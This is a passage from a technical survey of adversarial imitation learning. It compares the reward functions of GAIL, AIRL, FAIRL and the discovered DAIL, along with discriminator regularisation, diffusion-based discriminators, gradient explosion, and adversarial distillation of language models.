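*On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) analyses an extreme case in which NCE replaces its noise with a copy of the current model after every step. The gradient is then exactly half that of maximum likelihood. For the Gaussian mean, a step size of 0.2 closes 10% of the remaining distance each step, so the distance falls from 8 to 0.1 in 42 steps. GAIL has no such guarantee because it trains the policy separately from the discriminator, and Goodfellow warns that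 such training might oscillate.

The theorem also doesn't cover GAIL's optimiser, Adam. Adam divides each component of the gradient by a running average of its size, which makes it closer to normalised gradient descent than to ordinary gradient descent. Arenz and Neumann also note that practitioners often keep the discriminator short of its optimum so that the policy's gradient doesn't vanish.

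## Discriminators weakened or strengthened on purpose

GAIL's discriminator rarely reaches the maximum of its objective. Many researchers deliberately weaken it further, while others replace it with a much more powerful model. Both changes alter the bound, but the policy receives a reward calculated from the logit at each state-action pair, not the bound's value.

### From logits to rewards

GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, equals $\log(1+e^{\ell})$, where $\ell$ is the discriminator's logit. AIRL uses $\ell$ itself, and FAIRL uses $-\ell e^{\ell}$. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) also tested $\log D$ in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*

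| Reward | $\ell=-2$ | $\ell=-1$ | $\ell=0$ | $\ell=1$ | $\ell=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 2.13 |
| AIRL | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| FAIRL | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0 | −2.72 | −14.78 |
| $\log D$ | −2.13 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.13 |

With an ideal discriminator, any reward $R(\ell)$ that never falls as the logit rises corresponds to some f-divergence. Choose a function $g$ with

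$$g'(v) = -R(-\log v), \qquad g(1)=0.$$

This derivative never decreases as $v$ increases, so $g$ is convex and $\mathbb{E}_P[g(q/p)]$ is an f-divergence with the roles of expert and learner exchanged. The derivative of this divergence with respect to $q(x)$ is $g'(q/p)$, which equals $-R(\ell(x))$. A small policy step that raises the return under $R$ therefore lowers the divergence. The divergence is a multiple of JS for GAIL's reward, reverse KL for AIRL's, and twice KL$(M,P)$ for $\log D$, where $M$ is the equal mixture of expert and learner.

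FAIRL's reward doesn't qualify, because it peaks at $\ell=-1$ and then falls. Its average under the learner is minus the forward KL, but the policy step holds the reward fixed. In the two-action example, where the expert takes the first action 75% of the time and the learner 25%, the rewards are −3.30 for the first action and 0.37 for the second, so the policy step moves the learner further from the expert. Below $\ell=-1$ the reward does rise with the logit, so FAIRL can still guide a learner that the discriminator recognises easily. Ghasemipour and colleagues got good results with it, but Orsini and colleagues found it much worse than the other rewards. They suspect the exponential term is the cause, and limiting the size of the rewards helped considerably.

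### How a larger gap can improve the reward

The half-slope discriminator had a nearly tight bound but rewards of the wrong size. The opposite can also happen. Suppose the expert always steers at 10 degrees, while the learner steers at 8 degrees half the time and at −40 degrees the other half. An unrestricted discriminator separates the two policies perfectly and scores 0.693. It gives both of the learner's actions a GAIL reward of 0, so the rewards do not favour the nearly correct action.

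Limiting the slope of the logit to 0.1 per degree makes the best logits 0.74 at 10 degrees, 0.54 at 8 and −4.26 at −40. The score drops to 0.245, which leaves a gap of 0.448, but the rewards become 1.00 at 8 degrees and 0.01 at −40, so moving towards the expert now increases the policy's reward.

A function whose slope never exceeds a limit $L$ is called $L$-Lipschitz. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* argues that this property of the reward is what stabilises GAIL when the policy learns from stored experience, known as off-policy learning. (The 2020 paper supports the argument with both experiments and theory.) *On the Benefits of Inducing Local Lipschitzness for Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2021) relates the slope of the reward to that of the action values. If a small difference between two states grows by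 at most a factor $K$ per step, the slope of the value is at most

$$L\,(1+\gamma K+\gamma^2K^2+\dots)=\frac{L}{1-\gamma K},$$

provided that $\gamma K<1$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $K=1$, the limit is $100L$. With $K=1.02$ there is no limit, so a smooth reward alone doesn't guarantee a smooth value.

### Ways to weaken a discriminator

A gradient penalty raises the discriminator's loss when the slope of its output differs from a target, usually 1. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, so that no matrix magnifies differences. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay continually shrinks the weights. A variational bottleneck adds noise to an internal layer and penalises the information the layer carries about the input.

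Spectral normalisation removes functions from the discriminator class, so it can widen the gap between the f-divergence and the best lower bound the class can give. The penalties and dropout leave the class unchanged but steer training away from its best-scoring discriminator, so the trained discriminator falls further short of that bound.

### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues compared these choices on a larger scale than any earlier study of adversarial imitation. They built one program with more than 50 adjustable settings and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five were locomotion tasks with demonstrations from a trained agent. In the other five, a simulated hand aligned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail, with both human and artificial demonstrations for the door and hammer tasks. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from which they kept every twentieth state-action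 pair.

They first drew all settings at random, removed clearly bad options and repeated the experiment with the rest. To compare the values of one setting, they took the 95th percentile of performance for each value, which is roughly what the best of 13 random configurations would achieve. Their performance measure averaged returns throughout training, so it favoured fast learning as well as good final policies.

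Regularisation gave little or no improvement on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant. It mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks, where spectral normalisation was the best choice overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay all performed about equally well, and only slightly worse than spectral normalisation. This surprised the researchers, who had not seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation.

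However, their unregularised discriminators may still have been weak. Without a regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was $10^{-6}$, more than a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this slow training acts as a regulariser. It keeps the discriminator below the best score its class can reach, as an explicit penalty would.

Learning from human demonstrations required more regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates than learning from artificial ones. AIRL's reward worked best with artificial demonstrations, and GAIL's with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suggest that JS suits human data because it stays finite when an exact match is impossible. The human demonstrators could end an episode when they chose, but the learner could not.

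This explanation relies on a nearly ideal discriminator, but small, heavily regularised discriminators worked best in the human-data runs, and their logits may have been far from $\log(p/q)$. A simpler explanation is that GAIL's reward never falls below zero, so one very negative logit can't dominate a policy update. The study has human data for only two tasks, which is too little to distinguish between these explanations.

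### Diffusion models as discriminators

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. During training, we add random noise $\epsilon$ to an example and ask a network to predict that noise. The error should be lower for examples that resemble the training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DiffAIL*, turn this error into a discriminator:

$$D(x,\epsilon,t)=\exp\!\big(-\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t)\rVert^2\big).$$

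Here $x_t$ is the state-action pair with noise of level $t$ added, and $\epsilon_\phi$ is the network's prediction. The loss is still GAIL's, averaged over noise levels. Its score remains a lower bound on JS, because the added noise has the same distribution for expert and learner.

Training lowers the network's squared error on expert pairs and raises it on learner pairs. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator output is 1/2, so the squared error must be $\log 2$ on every pair. The network is therefore not simply a model of the expert's data, and near a match the ideal network denoises poorly.

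The table gives the best average return during training with one expert trajectory.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | DiffAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,402 | 2,916 | 3,382 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 4,383 | 5,362 |
| Ant | 4,228 | 4,530 | 5,143 |
| Walker | 6,717 | 1,943 | 6,292 |

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested whether their discriminator recognised 36 unseen expert trajectories. Its output was at least 0.5 for 99% of pairs on Ant, compared with 82% for GAIL's, and it also did better on the other three tasks. The test used only expert pairs, so a discriminator that labelled every pair as expert would score 100%.

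The correlation between learned and true returns during training is stronger evidence. With DiffAIL, it was at least 0.97 on all four tasks. With GAIL, it ranged from −0.89 to 0.97, so on one task the true return tended to fall as the learned return rose.

Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning (DRAIL; Lai et al., 2024) gives the network an extra label for "expert" or "learner". According to *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), the logit is the denoising error with the learner label minus the error with the expert label. When the learner matches the expert, the two errors only have to be equal, so both can stay low. The same paper says that DRAIL gives a more robust reward and overfits the demonstrations less than a GAN-style discriminator, but it gives no figures.

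These methods need to train the discriminator on the learner's behaviour. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) warns that a policy can exploit a frozen diffusion model by finding states that have a low denoising error but look nothing like the expert's. Adversarial training raises the error in those states.

The way a method combines noise levels also affects the reward. DiffAIL calculates GAIL's reward at each level and averages the results, while *SD2AIL* (2025) averages the discriminator's outputs and then calculates the reward. If one of ten levels gives an output of 0.9999 and the rest give 0.1, DiffAIL's reward is 1.02 and SD2AIL's is 0.21. Averaging the outputs first prevents one overconfident prediction from dominating the reward.

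### Capacity or smoothness?

These results don't show whether a diffusion discriminator helps because it can represent more functions. DiffAIL also uses a gradient penalty, whose strength Wang, Wu and colleagues tuned, and it averages rewards over ten noise levels. Using more levels made training more stable, but this may be because averaging smooths the reward.

A clean test would train ordinary and diffusion discriminators under the same set of slope limits, keeping the policy algorithm fixed. It would also measure each discriminator's score on held-out pairs from both policies. The controlled comparison in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) instead fixes the learned reward and varies the type of policy.

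The closest evidence comes from Orsini and colleagues, who varied network size and regularisation independently. One hidden layer gave the best results on every task, and its width was usually secondary. Extra capacity therefore seems to have mattered less than regularisation on the hard tasks. But weight decay and dropout can limit both capacity and slope, so even this study doesn't separate their effects. It also didn't test diffusion networks or the variational bottleneck.

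### Does GAIL settle at a match?

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) models training as a continuous process in which the policy and an unrestricted discriminator change together. At the desired end point, $D=1/2$ everywhere and the policy equals the expert's. GAIL with an entropy bonus can't stay at this point, because the discriminator rewards every action equally while the bonus still rewards randomness. The policy therefore drifts away from any expert that is not already as random as possible.

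Without the bonus, the desired end point is an equilibrium. Ho and Ermon used the bonus only on Reacher in their 2016 experiments, so this argument doesn't explain instability on their other tasks.

Luo and colleagues add a correction from control theory that pulls the discriminator towards 1/2 at the rate

$$-k\left(D-\tfrac12\right).$$

This is equivalent to a penalty of $\tfrac{k}{2}(D-\tfrac12)^2$. In the two-action example, the ideal outputs are 0.75 and 0.25. With $k=10$ they become 0.57 and 0.43, and the score falls from 0.131 to 0.062. The outputs still identify the correct action, but the difference between them is smaller.

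They prove that adding a second correction, this one to the policy, makes training converge from nearby starting points when each episode has only one step. This correction uses the expert's action probabilities, which a real learner doesn't know. Their equations also don't keep the learner's action probabilities summing to one. If we restore that constraint and remove the entropy bonus, the one-state version converges from nearby starting points without any correction. Real training uses finite steps, limited networks and long trajectories, any of which could still cause oscillation.

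Adding the regulariser to an off-policy version of GAIL sped up learning and reduced the oscillations on five simulated control tasks. It also brought the learner's distribution closer to the expert's.

### Exploding gradients

GAIL can fail more abruptly when the policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ran three deterministic versions 11 times on each of three tasks. They report that more than 36% of runs failed, usually early in training. The two versions with random policies always converged, though they needed about ten times as much data.

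They try to explain the failures with a theorem about a Gaussian policy whose variance shrinks to zero. They argue that if the policy's average action $h$ differs from the expert's action $a$, the gradient becomes infinite because it contains the factor $(a-h)/\sigma^2$. But their formula also contains the policy's probability density at $a$, which shrinks exponentially. For a difference of 0.1, the product of these two factors is 43 at $\sigma=0.05$ and about $8\times10^{-18}$ at $\sigma=0.01$. The remaining logarithmic factor grows too slowly to compensate, so this expression tends to zero rather than infinity.

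The failures do occur, and a steep discriminator could cause them. These algorithms update the policy using the slope of the estimated value with respect to the action. A discriminator that separates two nearby actions too sharply can make that slope very large. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a related problem, in which an overconfident discriminator gives a poor action an output near 1 and GAIL's reward spikes.

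Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that capping the reward at 5 made one deterministic method much more reliable without slowing it down. They also argue that AIRL's reward is safer because it becomes extreme over a smaller range of discriminator outputs, but the difference is tiny. GAIL's reward passes 5 when $D$ exceeds 0.99326, and AIRL's when $D$ exceeds 0.99331. Orsini and colleagues, whose study covered many more settings, found only small gains from clipping GAIL's reward.

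### Searching for a better reward function

In October 2025, Chirra and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to search for new functions that convert logits into rewards, starting with the four in the table above. In each round, they gave the model pairs of functions with their scores, and it wrote code for a new function based on each pair. They trained policies with every candidate on the Space Invaders game from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and kept the ten functions that produced the smallest Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. They tested 200 candidates in three hours, with the policy and discriminator settings fixed.

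The best function, which they call Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL), was

$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,[\tanh(\ell)+1]=\sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(2\ell),$$

where $\sigma(\ell)=1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ is the discriminator's output. The reward stays between 0 and 1. On Space Invaders, it reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the normalised return by 12.5%.

They then tested it on two other MinAtar games and five simulated robot tasks, using ten demonstrations each. DAIL beat GAIL, AIRL, FAIRL and $\log D$ on the games. On the robot tasks it had the highest mean return, though its median was slightly below AIRL's. A further comparison used rewards derived from other divergences and a version of GAIL based on the Wasserstein distance. In the table, 0 is a random policy's return and 1 is the expert's.

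| Task | DAIL | Squared Hellinger | Pearson | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.66 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Breakout | 1.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Ant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Hopper | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| Reacher | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

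DAIL's return on Hopper is 65% above the expert's on this scale, so the learner can't have matched the expert's occupancy measure.

Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to how DAIL treats poor behaviour. Most of the learner's logits lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that they associate with nearly random policies. At $\ell=-2$, DAIL's reward is less than 1% of its value at $\ell=0$, while GAIL's is 18% of its value there. When they tested the two factors of DAIL's reward separately, $\sigma(2\ell)$ did better than $\sigma(\ell)$, and the product did better than either. Of these three functions, those that reduce the reward more sharply for low logits did better.

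A second search on Space Invaders found functions with similar shapes, and a search on Breakout found DAIL's function again, apart from a factor of two. DAIL also beat GAIL on Space Invaders with a different policy algorithm.

### Does the divergence explain performance?

Chirra and colleagues write that their function doesn't correspond to a valid f-divergence. In fact it does, because it rises with the logit. The construction at the start of this section gives

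$$g'(v)=-\frac{1}{(1+v)(1+v^2)},$$

which increases with $v$, so $g$ is convex. With an ideal discriminator, a small policy step under DAIL's reward therefore lowers a genuine f-divergence, just as GAIL's does. Having a divergence behind it can't be what makes one reward better than another.

The near-zero scores on Asterix and Breakout seem to have a different cause. The rewards for squared Hellinger, Pearson and total variation are negative whenever $\ell<0$, and most of the learner's logits were negative. Episodes in these games vary in length, so negative rewards encourage the policy to lose quickly. Dropping the −1 from the squared Hellinger reward, $e^{\ell/2}-1$, would make it positive everywhere without changing the divergence, but could completely change what the policy learns.

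The best reward also depended on the regulariser. These are average scores over the three games:

| Reward | None | Weight decay | Entropy bonus on $D$ | Spectral normalisation | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GAIL | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

GAIL did best with no regulariser and worst with spectral normalisation, which was the best overall choice in the study by Orsini and colleagues. One possible reason is that spectral normalisation keeps the logits close together. GAIL's rewards would then all be near 0.69, and the agent's total reward would depend more on how long it survives than on how well it imitates.

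The divergence still matters when the policy can't match the expert, as in the example of passing a tree on either side. But training approximately minimises the named divergence only if the discriminator is nearly ideal. In these experiments, the results seem to depend less on the divergence than on the sign of the reward, its slope over the logits that the learner produces, and the choice of regulariser.

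### Language models trained against a discriminator

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) train a student language model to imitate a teacher when only the teacher's text is available. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a discriminator alongside the student and uses its score as the student's reward. A 14-billion-parameter student performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat responses.

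*SODA* (2026) describes how GAD trains the discriminator to rank a teacher response $y_T$ above a student response $y_S$. The usual loss for such a ranking is

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y_T)-s(y_S)\big),$$

where $s$ is the score. The best score is $\log(p/q)$ plus any constant for each prompt. GAD's policy step compares responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average score, so the constant has no effect. This avoids the problem of a wrong offset, but the differences between scores still matter. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies the conversion of scores into these relative rewards as the main challenge. *GLARE* (2026), which trains a model to continue meetings, also uses a ranking discriminator and takes its negative examples from the current model.

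*Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a language model to give correct answers in a human style. Its discriminator receives selected features of each response instead of the raw text, so the bound cannot exceed the JS divergence between the two distributions of those features. The discriminator's learning rate is only $5\times10^{-7}$, and its training data include older responses so that it continues to recognise past mistakes.

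An automatic checker also removes incorrect responses before they reach the discriminator. Otherwise the discriminator could score well just by recognising wrong answers, which the checker already detects. Filtering makes the discriminator rely on how correct responses differ from human ones.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, remove the separate discriminator altogether. They use the language model's own probabilities as the logit:

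$$\ell(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}+\gamma.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the negative examples, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants (this $\gamma$ is not the discount factor). Training this logit to separate human responses from generated ones updates the policy directly. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, the best policy equals the human data distribution, if the model can represent it. A smaller $\beta$ moves the policy further. In the two-action example, one full round with $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0$ moves the learner's probability of the first action from 0.25 to 0.92, past the expert's 0.75.
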